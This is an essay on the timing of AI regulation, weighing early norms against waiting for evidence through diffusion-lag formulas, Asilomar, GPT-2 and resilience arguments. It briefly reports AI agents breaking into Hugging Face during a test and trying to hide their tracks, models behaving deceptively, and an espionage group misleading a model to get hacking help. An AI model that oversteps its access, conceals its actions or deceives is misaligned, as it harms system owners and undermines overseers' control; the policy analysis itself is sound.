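Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (December 2026) also recommends that governments and industry use the time before an ability spreads to strengthen likely targets. It gives governments a larger role than OpenAI does. It proposes mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, identity checks on people who get access to high-risk abilities, and plans for responding when safeguards fail. It covers biology and cryptography as well as hacking.

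All three proposals depend on defenders finishing before attackers catch up. Commey's model gives the chance that a selected group of defenders does so:

chance of a head start = m / (m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)w))

Here m is the yearly rate at which defenders finish deploying protection, s is the yearly rate at which capable attackers get a substitute, and w is the time in years until public release. Commey sets s at 0.95 for illustration, so attackers need a little over a year on average. If defenders need six months on average and public release comes after six months, defenders have a 52% chance of finishing before attackers get a substitute or the public gets access. Delaying release to a year raises that chance to 64%, while cutting the defenders' average time to two months instead raises it to 84%. With these numbers, faster deployment of protection helps more than a longer delay.

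Restricted access can also hold back defenders more than attackers. A state agency may steal the model or buy access through a reseller, while a small hospital waits for permission. Commey finds that restriction gives sophisticated attackers an advantage over ordinary defenders if the attackers get substitutes faster. This doesn't show that open release is better, because opportunistic criminals, who have few other ways to get the ability, may gain the most from it.

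### When a rule has to pass

New rules also take time. Suppose the frontier reaches a dangerous capability at time T, the open-weight lag is L months, and a rule takes effect P months after it passes. To be in force before the capability is generally available, the rule must pass by

T + L − P

If a capability spreads four to seven months after the frontier reaches it, a rule that takes effect 18 months after it passes, as in the SAFE AI Act, must pass 11 to 14 months before the frontier reaches the capability to be in force by the time it spreads. The table shows how this deadline changes for shorter delays between passage and taking effect.

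| Months from passage to force | Deadline if the lag is 4 months | Deadline if the lag is 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 14 months before T | 11 months before T |
| 12 | 8 months before T | 5 months before T |
| 6 | 2 months before T | 1 month after T |

An 18-month rule for the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, would have had to pass between February and May 2025. Models could do only short hacking tasks then, so legislators would have had to act on a forecast. Even the hacking trends available later that year put such abilities much too far in the future.

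The sum starts when a rule passes, so it leaves out the time needed to write and debate the rule. If that takes a year, work on an 18-month rule has to begin about two years before the frontier reaches the capability. The sum also treats T as known, but a developer may have a model for months before announcing it, or may not realise what the model can do. Brockman admits that OpenAI underestimated its models' real-world hacking abilities until its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

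Some rules also need a deadline earlier than general availability. The Chinese espionage group in 2025 used a closed model, so a rule on account monitoring would have been useful as soon as that model was released. Such a rule must pass by T − P, which is 18 months before T in this example. If a rule requires companies to strengthen their systems, they also need time to do the work. If that takes six months, the rule's deadline is six months earlier than the table shows.

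A rule against releasing dangerous open-weight models has to take effect before the first such release and bind the developer who would make it. GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro all came from Chinese companies, so an American or European rule passed on time could still have left their files available to download. Other rules may have a later deadline, because attackers still need time after an open-weight release to obtain hardware and plan attacks.

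## The case for setting norms before serious harm

A rule that takes a year or more to come into force often has to pass before anyone has suffered the harm it addresses. Its supporters therefore need reasons that don't depend on existing victims. They usually give six, some of which justify much stricter rules than others. For example, a good argument for making developers report their test results may be too weak to justify blocking a release.

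### Entrenchment

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described the problem now known as the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows its effects. By the time the effects are clear, businesses and habits depend on the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive. Supporters of early norms conclude that governments should act while change is still easy.

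Bommasani and colleagues use the internet as an example. Its designers built it for a small community whose members trusted each other. Researchers were calling for better security in 1976, when one article counted 339 computer crimes from a single year. In 1988 a graduate student's experimental program, the Morris worm, spread to 5–10% of all connected machines within a day. A court convicted the student, but the weaknesses remained because by then too much depended on the existing design. The example is incomplete, because nobody knows whether a more secure internet would have grown as fast. The openness that helped the worm spread also made the network easy to join.

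The main objection to acting early also comes from the dilemma. If nobody knows a technology's effects at first, early rules will probably target the wrong ones. Amodei cites the dilemma in his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* when explaining why Anthropic favoured only transparency rules in 2023 and 2024. He says the company has had this problem with its own safety policy. When it lists requirements for future models, those that turn out to matter little can take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list.

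Collingridge's answer was to make decisions that are easy to reverse rather than rely on better predictions. For AI, this favours norms with regular reviews or expiry dates over laws that fix technical details for a decade. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) similarly recommends putting early versions of risk management into practice and then improving them, as companies do with AI products.

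Entrenchment is probably a weaker argument for setting norms early for AI models than it was for the internet. Developers replace their models often and can change the safeguards on a hosted model quickly. Businesses built on unrestricted access, and the investments that depend on them, are harder to change.

### Irreversibility

A government can lift a ban on releasing a model's files later, but it can't recall files that people have already downloaded. No one can recall a pathogen that is spreading from person to person, either. Societies usually learn about a technology's dangers from early accidents and then fix the problem. This works if the first accidents are small and the fix reaches every copy. If neither is true, the norm has to be set before the first release.

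*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) argues that developers may not recognise the danger in time. Models can have harmful abilities that tests miss, and safeguards can fail after release. The paper therefore calls for rules for models that *could* be dangerous, and suggests using the computing power used in training as a first way to identify them. The rules would include safety standards, reports to regulators and some means of enforcement, possibly licences.

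Seven of the paper's 24 authors listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft among their affiliations. Large companies can afford a licence more easily than new competitors can, so these employers might have gained from the proposal. But the authors also warned against overregulation, and most of them worked elsewhere.

A clean record so far is weak evidence of safety. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986.

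But irreversibility alone doesn't show that a delay is worthwhile. Suppose that holding back a model for a year costs society $1 billion in lost benefits, and that releasing it now carries a 2% chance of an attack that does $100 billion in damage. If a year of testing would certainly reveal the danger, the delay prevents $2 billion in expected damage, which is more than it costs. But if testing has only a one-in-four chance of revealing the danger, the delay prevents $500 million in expected damage, which doesn't justify the $1 billion cost.

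A delay also achieves less if another developer releases a similar model in the meantime, as Chinese companies have done within months of American ones. Supporters of a delay can reply that even a few months help defenders, and that an engineered epidemic would be bad enough to justify a delay that reduces the risk only slightly. This reply is strongest for biology and weaker for hacking, where defenders need capable models too. It hardly applies to fraud, where each case is small and the rules can improve as cases accumulate.

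### Lead time

A government that wants to test models before release has to hire specialists, get access to the models, build secure facilities and decide what counts as passing. It can't do all this in the weeks between a warning and a release. If preparation takes years and a dangerous ability can be foreseen only months ahead, it has to start before the evidence is clear.

The best-known deadline comes from Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* (October 2024), which urged governments to act within eighteen months. Anthropic noted that the best score on a test of real programming problems had risen from 2% to 49% in a year, and said its unreleased systems were still improving. About a year earlier, it had warned that frontier models might pose real risks in hacking and weapons within two to three years. Anthropic preferred a federal law but doubted Congress would move fast enough,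 so it suggested state laws as a backstop.

The eighteen months ended in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public because of its hacking abilities. The warning was therefore about right for hacking, though the evidence on biological weapons is still too mixed to say. Three American states had backed transparency rules by about then, but Amodei worries that the first government actions are at least a year behind the technology.

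Anthropic stood to gain from the law it proposed. The law would have required developers to publish safety policies like the one Anthropic already had, so competitors without one would have faced more new work. It would also have stopped competitors from saving money by neglecting safeguards. Part of the warning rested on systems that only Anthropic could see, so outsiders could not fully check it.

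The most serious objection is that a government may spend years preparing for the wrong thing. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of pandemic influenza, which topped Britain's list of national risks from 2008 to 2020. The plans did not anticipate a disease that people without symptoms could spread, so they worked poorly against Covid-19.

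Mengesha and colleagues conclude that governments should build abilities that are useful in many different crises. In a pilot, they rated 13 such abilities against scenarios that included AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks, and judged that governments could rarely use them in time without preparing first. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every way of setting priorities. The ratings are only illustrative, because the researchers did the rating themselves and covered a fifth of their list. Still, the general point is a fairly good answer to the objection that the forecast may be wrong, because trained staff and secure laboratories would remain useful in that case, whereas a detailed rule about one threat may not.

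### The quality of rules written after a disaster

Anthropic also warned that delay could lead to "knee-jerk regulation" that slows progress without preventing harm. After a disaster, the public wants action within weeks. Lawmakers then have little time to consult experts or consider side effects, and the resulting law can stay in force for years. Supporters of early norms conclude that governments will write better rules if they write them before a disaster.

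Evidence from other fields is mixed. The USA PATRIOT Act became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and many members of Congress had little chance to study the final text. The government later used one section of the act to collect records of millions of Americans' phone calls, until Congress ended the programme in 2015.

The American drug law of 1938 is a good counterexample. In 1937 a company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous liquid, which killed more than 100 people. No law had required the company to test the medicine for safety. Within a year, Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them, and that requirement is still part of American drug regulation. But the law's supporters had introduced their first bill in 1933, so they had already worked on the text for years when the disaster brought them the votes to pass it.

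A rule made without a crisis can also be poor, because the industry may be the only group paying close attention. Evidence that smoking caused lung cancer was strong by the 1950s. Yet, as Bommasani and colleagues recount, the first American regulation, in 1966, only required cigarette packs to say that smoking "may be hazardous". Tobacco companies had lobbied against anything stronger, and weak federal rules then overrode tougher efforts by states. Anthropic has argued that Congress should not override state AI laws unless the federal rules on catastrophic risk are at least as strict as the strongest measures in the company's own policy proposals.

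These few cases suggest that preparation matters more than whether a law passes before or after a disaster. They support drafting rules early, even if legislators won't vote for them yet.

In December 2026, Microsoft said that governments should not wait for a crisis, and that the difficulty of predicting AI strengthens the case for adaptable rules. According to *Microsoft says 'AI is slipping beyond our control', seeks a safety law* (Constantin, 2026), the company's president, Brad Smith, wants Congress to pass a law in the first half of 2027 that lets the government stop the release of dangerous models. Congress would have roughly six months, so this law would be fairly rushed too.

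Microsoft has business reasons to want such a law. In The Next Web's *the US is regulating AI with rules nobody can read* (2026), Smith complained that businesses can't plan without rules. Microsoft also wants cloud providers to check who their customers are, which a company of its size can do more easily than a small competitor. Government testing would apply only at the "true frontier", so much of the burden could fall on other developers. But some of Microsoft's ideas would hurt the company. Constantin reports that Smith suggested the computing power for the most advanced AI might eventually belong in a national laboratory instead of at companies like Microsoft.

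Microsoft has asked for rules before. GeekWire reported that its 2023 plan included licences for powerful models. Its president, Brad Smith, has trusted companies more on other subjects, saying in February 2026 that AI companies don't need laws to do the right thing on matters such as child safety (Hersey, 2026, *Microsoft president says AI firms know the right thing to do*). By December, his message was that the AI sector would not save itself (Giella, 2026, *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves*).

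Microsoft wants to leave open-weight models out of government testing to spare smaller developers rules they can't meet. That is an important gap in the plan, because nobody can recall those models after release.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues argue that some rules would produce the evidence that many opponents of early regulation want to see first. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Regulators who don't know whether an ingredient is harmful may have reason to postpone a ban, but they also have reason to require labelling.

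Casper and colleagues list 15 measures of this kind, including registering frontier models, reporting risk assessments and serious incidents, letting independent experts test models, and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had nine of these fully in place and five partly. Britain had only one, a government institute that studies AI.

Without such rules, companies may hide evidence or never create it. They know the most about their own models but have little reason to publish bad news. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies about written records of possible dangers, because an opposing lawyer could use them in court. Bommasani and colleagues want outsiders to check what companies disclose, citing ExxonMobil, whose researchers predicted global warming quite accurately while the company publicly stressed how uncertain the science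 was.

One objection is that reporting burdens developers. Casper and colleagues reply that large developers have already promised to do much of this work. Another objection is that the reports will lead to stricter rules later. They answer that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work. People who think the danger is exaggerated also have a reason to want more tests, because the results can be reassuring. The Active Site trial, for example, led forecasters to lower their estimates of biological risk.

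A harder problem is that reports don't stop attacks. A country could adopt all 15 measures and still learn about a dangerous model only after its release. The argument therefore justifies acting early on reporting and testing, but bans and licences need further reasons.

Casper and colleagues are academics, and their own field would benefit from better access to models. They also looked into their opponents' interests and found that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article that asked for strong evidence before far-reaching rules, did not disclose the company ties of five of its 17 authors. But the two sides are closer than this dispute suggests. Rishi Bommasani, the article's first author, was also a lead writer of the California report, which recommends rules that generate evidence.

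### Deciding now and binding later

An if-then commitment lets people agree on a rule without agreeing on when it will be necessary. Karnofsky (2024) describes the general form in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*: if a model has a certain dangerous capability, certain safeguards must be in place, and the developer delays the model if they aren't ready. His main example is a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer could release such a model only in ways that reliably stop determined users from getting that advice. It would also have to store the model securely enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.

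People who think this capability is close can expect the safeguards soon. People who think it will never arrive can expect to pay for little more than testing. The expected cost of an if-then rule is

c + p × [(1 − m) × S + m × D]

Here c is the cost of testing, p is the chance that the model reaches the threshold, and m is the chance that the tests miss it if it does. S is the cost of the safeguards, and D is the damage if a dangerous model lacks them. Suppose that c is $5 million, S is $100 million, D is $2 billion and p is 20%. If the tests miss one dangerous model in ten, the expected cost of waiting for the threshold is $63 million, compared with $100 million for requiring the safeguards immediately. If they miss three in ten, it rises to $139 million, and waiting is the worse choice. With these invented numbers, the two policies cost the same when the tests miss about one dangerous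 model in five.

An if-then rule imposes little burden only if its tests are good. Karnofsky suggests a safety margin, with safeguards required once tests show a model getting close to the threshold. This reduces the chance of missing a dangerous model, but some harmless ones will need safeguards. Testing may also take more work than supporters expect, given how much effort Anthropic has spent on requirements that turned out to matter little.

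People may also ignore a threshold once a model crosses it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines promises that a reasonable person might have written in 2020, such as one to pause if AI behaved deceptively. Models have since behaved deceptively, and development has continued. Nobody actually made that promise, but the example shows how easily people get used to things that would once have alarmed them. Mengesha and colleagues add that developers now set quite different thresholds, that outsiders can't reliably tell when a model has crossed one, and that competition tends to defeat voluntary restraint.

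These are good reasons to put the commitment into law. Microsoft proposes that legislators create the powers in advance and that governments use them gradually. Officials could first demand more information, testing and safeguards, then restrict access to computing power if necessary.

If-then rules may also appeal to people who want to wait for evidence. The AI policy publication Transformer noted that the 2024 article on evidence-based policy called for a plan matching policy responses to possible future conditions, which is very similar to an if-then commitment. Karnofsky helped develop if-then commitments and encouraged companies to adopt them, so he had a stake in their success. He was also married to Anthropic's president when he wrote his paper, and he joined the company in 2025.

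### The Asilomar precedent

Supporters of early norms often cite a meeting of biologists at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Scientists had recently learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared that a modified bacterium could escape and spread disease or cancer. In 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues had publicly asked researchers to postpone certain experiments. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar to decide how the work could resume.

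The participants agreed that most experiments could go ahead with precautions that matched the estimated risk. For riskier work, researchers would use more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the lab. They also agreed to postpone a few kinds of experiment, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into detailed guidelines for the research it funded.

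The guidelines were strict at first. The risks looked smaller than many had expected once researchers gained experience and tested some of the feared hazards directly. The NIH relaxed the guidelines from 1978 onwards, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt. Researchers used the new methods to produce human insulin, which American regulators approved as a medicine in 1982. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that people can set a norm before any harm, loosen it as they learn more, and still get the benefits of a technology. Sceptics can answer that the precautions slowed research to prevent a danger that was mostly imaginary, and James Watson came to regret signing the 1974 letter.

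The Asilomar precedent is less helpful for misuse. The conference's organisers left biological weapons off the agenda and concentrated on accidents. A scientist who fears an accident has reasons to follow safety rules, while an attacker doesn't. Asilomar also depended on a fairly small group of researchers, many of them publicly funded, so the NIH could enforce its guidelines by withholding grants. Frontier AI developers raise their money privately, compete with one another and work in several countries.

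Loosening the rules is also harder for AI. An experiment that was safe in 1976 was still safe in 1982, so the NIH could exempt it permanently. But a test showing that one AI model is harmless is weak evidence that the model replacing it a few months later will be harmless too.

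## The case for waiting for evidence

Few opponents of early norms object to all of them. Some of their arguments apply to any rule written before serious harm occurs, even a duty to report test results. Others apply only to limits on who may build, release or use a model, such as licences and bans on open-weight releases. It is therefore consistent to oppose licences and support compulsory reporting, as several of the best-known sceptics do.

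### Rules aimed at the wrong thing

The Collingridge dilemma is a problem for anyone drafting a rule early, because the rule has to pick out dangerous models by some feature and nobody yet knows which feature matters. Lawmakers have mostly chosen the amount of computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier models uses a threshold of 10²⁶.

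Sceptics object that such thresholds soon go out of date, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation. If a dangerous ability first takes C operations, the threshold is θ, and the computation needed shrinks by a factor of g each year, the ability slips under the threshold after

years = ln(C / θ) / ln(g)

Suppose C is 10²⁶, θ is 10²⁵ and g is 3 (an invented rate). The rule then stops covering new models with that ability after about two years. Something like this has already happened with DeepSeek's R1. By outside estimates, it was trained with less than half the compute set by the European threshold, yet the California report listed it as a frontier model.

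The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader version of the objection in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think governing AI by assessing its risks in advance works poorly, because the risks are so hard to determine before people use a system. They also distrust estimates of catastrophic risk. An insurer can work out the odds of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, but AI catastrophes have no such record, so the estimates are personal judgements. These often differ by orders of magnitude, as forecasts of a human-caused epidemic did.

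But waiting helps only if later evidence will answer the question. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. In early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. More observation is unlikely to settle a 10% estimate of nuclear war within a decade. They use the distinction to discuss AI that acts against its makers' wishes, but it applies to misuse too. A good enough trial could show whether a model can help a novice make a virus, so that question is like the asteroid. Whether anyone will try is more like the war, because a government that waits to find out will learn the answer only when someone attacks.

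The objection is therefore a strong argument against fixing technical details in rules, but a weak one against testing. Whether a rule is easy to correct also matters. The European Commission, for example, can change its threshold and add models that fall below it.

### GPT-2 and the cost of false alarms

People who warn of dangers that don't arrive may be ignored later. The usual example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 but did not at first release in full. Synced (2019) reports that OpenAI held back the full version because it feared misuse such as fake news stories. OpenAI also worried about impersonation, abusive posts and phishing.

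OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months while outside researchers studied its risks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, though a person had picked which of GPT-2's articles to show. Another team showed that extremists could train the model to write propaganda for four ideologies. But when the full version came out in November, OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". OpenAI had only seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing.

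Researchers were divided from the start over OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) describes some as calling the delay a smart precaution and others as dismissing it as a publicity stunt. The delay also did little to limit access to the technology, since by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. OpenAI defended the release as practice. It kept to its schedule even after others had released larger models because it wanted a complete test case for developers of more powerful ones.

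OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 is unlikely to be the main reason nobody misused it. The second-largest version had been public since August, and readers rated its text almost as credible as the full model's (6.72 out of 10, against 6.91). The fear was mostly premature. Seven years later, a French agency did fill fake news sites with thousands of AI-written articles, but hardly anyone read them.

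Even careful people will raise many false alarms about a rare danger. Suppose one new model in ten is dangerous, and a developer warns about 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. Out of 100 models, it warns about nine dangerous and nine harmless ones, so half its warnings are wrong. If it instead warns about 30% of harmless models, three in four warnings are wrong. If the public expects every warning to come true, it will soon stop listening to a developer that is doing its job well.

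The charge of hype returned in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview. *The fear around Mythos is also self-serving AI hype* (Prakash, 2026) argued that India might be safer with more open-source resources than with a foreign company's model. The fear may well have served Anthropic's interests, but Mozilla's repairs and AISI's tests soon confirmed that the model's ability was real. GPT-2 had not used up the public's trust either, since within about a month the US administration had called in the heads of five AI companies to discuss the new model. That considerably weakens the argument that false alarms erode trust, although a run of them might do damage that a single one did not.

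### Small or unmeasured marginal risk

A rule against AI misuse can prevent only the harm that AI adds. Opponents of early rules say this marginal risk is often small, and a government that hasn't measured it has no good reason to restrict anything. Narayanan and Kapoor expect bioterrorists to find some use for language models, as people in most fields do. But they say bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, since information about such weapons is already online. The null result of the Active Site trial and the small AI-related share of losses reported to the FBI are consistent with this view.

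*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes a similar case about hacking. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders adopted the tools, and software became safer. Language models improve on tools that could already do far more than people could unaided.

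The hacking part of this argument is much weaker now. The older tools find flaws, but they don't write deceptive emails, try stolen logins across a network or sort the data afterwards. AI agents now do all three. Models also find flaws that the older tools miss. Mozilla had used such tools for years before Mythos Preview helped it find many more flaws in Firefox.

The argument for waiting is stronger in biology, where a search engine and a chatbot both leave the laboratory work to the user, so comparing them is fairer. But AI's benefit to novices could still be substantial. The Active Site trial was too small to rule that out, and novices with AI did much better on written and computer-based tasks. Measuring the benefit first also requires somebody with access to the newest models and enough money for a large trial. Developers may not volunteer for this, so the demand for evidence is itself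 a reason for rules on testing.

### Controls that hurt defenders

In 2011 and 2012, activists and researchers found that European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments. In response, the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 states that coordinated export controls on weapons and dual-use goods, added "intrusion software" to its control lists in December 2013. The new controls covered the tools for creating, delivering and operating such software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it.

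Security researchers objected that the new wording covered their own work. To get a flaw fixed, a researcher often has to show the software's maker how an attack would work. If the maker is in another country, that explanation could need an export licence. When the US Commerce Department proposed a strict version in 2015, Google expected to need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands. Hewlett-Packard stopped sponsoring a contest in Tokyo where researchers demonstrate flaws so that makers can repair them. The department withdrew its draft, and in December 2017 the member states exempted the disclosure of flaws and the exchange of information needed to respond to an attack.

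American controls on encryption went wrong in a similar way in the 1990s. According to the 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the government restricted exports of encryption software because criminals might use it, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action later undid the restrictions, and encryption went on to make online banking and shopping possible.

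The Wassenaar case is weaker evidence for waiting than it first appears, because the 2013 controls came after governments had already used the spyware against dissidents. The states failed because they wrote a broad definition without enough help from the people who would have to work under it, and they could make the same mistake after a disaster.

It is still a serious warning about hacking rules, because attackers and defenders need the same abilities. A filter that blocks explanations of an attack also blocks them for the maintainer who has to repair the flaw. An exemption for good purposes, like the one from 2017, is harder to apply to AI because users can lie to a model about their purpose, as the Chinese espionage group did to Claude in 2025. Checking users' identities would help, but small organisations with no security staff may never apply to be verified.

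### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to act before there is a disaster. They would put the effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to limit the damage from attacks or sudden jumps in capability.

They argue that whether a request is harmful often depends on facts the model doesn't have. A phisher might ask one model to summarise some social media profiles and another to write a persuasive email. Both tasks are ordinary, and the harm comes from software on the attacker's computer that combines them. A model strict enough to refuse these requests would also refuse them from marketers. They therefore want the main defences to be on the target's side: email filters, browser warnings, secure operating systems and staff training. For biological weapons, they favour controlling materials and screening DNA orders.

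They call the opposite approach nonproliferation, which includes licences for building models and bans on open-weight releases. They think it can't last, because the knowledge needed to build models is widespread and the cost keeps falling. Nonproliferation can also make society more fragile. If a few permitted models run thousands of services, one flaw exposes them all, much as computer worms spread in the 2000s because so many people used Windows.

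The 2026 essay adds a way to judge how far a government is going. An intervention becomes more "extraordinary" the more it

- restricts people because of harm that nobody has yet demonstrated
- puts the burden on someone other than the wrongdoer
- bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through emergency powers

A measure needs a stronger justification the more of these features it has. A licence for every new model has at least the first two. The essay also predicts that controls would escalate. Chip export controls and limits on closed models delay the spread of an ability by a few months at most, so a government determined to keep it scarce would next have to restrict open-weight models, and then perhaps published research.

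Events since then have mostly supported the view that restriction can't last long. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) called for urgent action on AI-enabled attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) takes this to mean that the agencies no longer believed anyone could confine such abilities to well-meaning users. Open-weight models caught up with Mythos Preview within months. By November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expected very capable models to remain widely available and called resilience the most neglected defence.

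Other events count against Kapoor and Narayanan's original position. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they concede that they underestimated how fast models would improve at hacking and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They now think it plausible that AI will upset the balance between attackers and defenders. The argument about missing context was also too pessimistic. A single request may look harmless to a model, but the model's developer can see everything an account does, which is how Anthropic caught the Chinese group. This monitoring doesn't help with open-weight models, for which defences at the target are almost the only protection.

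Resilience also takes time to build, and withholding a model for a few months can provide some of that time. Even the 2026 essay accepts voluntary testing before release, because it could give defenders time to prepare during Toner's "adaptation buffer". The more awkward problem is political, because resilience requires money from legislators and cooperation among agencies, hospitals, schools and power companies, while the executive can restrict a few AI companies by itself. The essay admits that this makes restriction tempting and that the US government has a poor record of building resilience.

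The critique *AI is not normal technology* accepts much of the resilience policy but rejects the reasoning behind it. It argues that gradual effects don't make AI comparable to earlier technologies, and that defenders must keep up with attackers precisely because AI is unusual. So people can agree on resilience without agreeing on what kind of technology AI is.

This may be a good argument against licensing, but it doesn't support waiting. Narayanan and Kapoor define resilience as action taken before harm, and their list of measures includes transparency requirements for developers, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and early warning systems. Supporters of early norms want nearly all of these too.

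### Large firms and foreign rivals

Rules cost a small company more, relative to its size, than a large one. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 10% of revenue for a company that earns $50 million and 0.05% for one that earns $10 billion. An early rule can therefore entrench the companies that lead when it passes. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that export controls and restricted releases could concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies, and draw money and attention away from repairing weak systems. Concentration can also slow safety research, because only the leading companies' own staff can examine the best models closely.

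But large companies don't always behave as this argument predicts. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in Congress published a draft of a national AI law. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry groups opposed it, as did labour and civil society groups. Lawmakers can also exempt small developers, though an exemption that covers open-weight models leaves the gap already noted in Microsoft's plan.

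The other half of the objection is that foreign developers will ignore the rules and overtake those who follow them. Narayanan and Kapoor, who oppose licensing, are less worried about this than many. They point out that companies in many industries, including American meatpackers and steamboat operators, once competed by neglecting safety, until regulation made them bear the cost. Among makers of self-driving cars, Waymo was cautious and pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence after taking more risks and Uber sold its self-driving unit. A few companies are a small sample, but they suggest that safety and commercial success can go together.

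They also expect countries to have their own reasons to regulate, because accidents mostly hurt people nearby. That reasoning doesn't extend to misuse, and they exclude attacks on other countries. A hacker in one country can use a model from a second to rob people in a third, so the country that tolerates lax safeguards may suffer little. The recent Chinese open-weight releases make this objection stronger than it was in 2025. It is a strong objection to a national ban on open-weight models but a much weaker one to a reporting duty, which burdens a leading developer little and still lets its own government know what is coming.

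### Accepting some harm for broad access

In October 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended wide access to AI on Politico's podcast *Decoded*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*, reports that when the host asked how OpenAI's view of new rules differed from Anthropic's, Altman said the world should accept some bad things in exchange for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. He would not give up that freedom to prevent every scam and major hack, because he thinks people will do far more good than harm with AI. He also said that shutting people out of AI's power and benefits would itself be a way for things to go horribly wrong. But he would not accept catastrophic risks.

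Narayanan and Kapoor make a more principled version of this argument. They hold that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On this view, a restriction needs a public justification, and a private estimate of the risk of catastrophe isn't enough. In their experience, many scholars opposed California's AI safety bill in 2024 for this reason.

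Altman has an obvious interest, since OpenAI sells access, and scam victims are often not the people who benefit. Still, societies accept thousands of road deaths a year so that people can drive, and few people would ban email to stop phishing. His position is hard to fault as an argument against trying to make all misuse impossible.

A technology can do far more good than harm and still need many safeguards, so its overall benefit settles little about whether a particular safeguard is worthwhile. Suppose people make a thousand good uses of a model for every bad one, each good use is worth $5, and the bad one does $4,000 of damage. The model is worth having, because the good uses are worth $5,000 in total. Now suppose a filter would spoil ten of the good uses, at a cost of $50. The filter is worth having if it has better than a 1-in-80 chance of stopping the bad use.

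Altman's exception for catastrophic risk also requires someone to find out which risks are catastrophic. He would accept "bounded risks", but a developer can't know that a risk is bounded without testing, preferably before release. OpenAI seems to agree. In August it backed a California law that requires companies to publish safety plans, and it asked the state to add monitoring of models during development.

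### Whether smaller incidents will prompt rules in time

If small incidents come before serious ones, governments can wait for the small ones and still act in time. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) says we should even welcome accidents that do little damage and are easy to understand. Officials announced a national computer emergency response team only five weeks after the Morris worm of 1988. The essay describes a similar opportunity in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Kapoor and Narayanan count such incidents as support for their view that AI develops gradually, so people can notice problems while they are still small. The agents' behaviour became public while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks.

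The year's two prominent warnings, Mythos Preview in April and the Hugging Face break-in in July, offer a fair test of this argument. Officials reacted quickly to the first. In early May, the administration proposed mandatory vetting of new models before release, like the approval of new medicines, according to the University of Maryland's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense*. The draft law in Congress followed in June. After the second warning, OpenAI paused training for two weeks and announced new security measures.

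Binding rules came more slowly. At the end of September, AI executives signed an agreement at the White House to establish voluntary standards. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Congress had passed no law on the technology by 5 October, nearly six months after the Mythos announcement. By then GLM-5.3, the open-weight model comparable to Mythos Preview, had been public for weeks. The warning about that ability came in time to help some defenders, but not in time for a federal law to pass before the ability spread.

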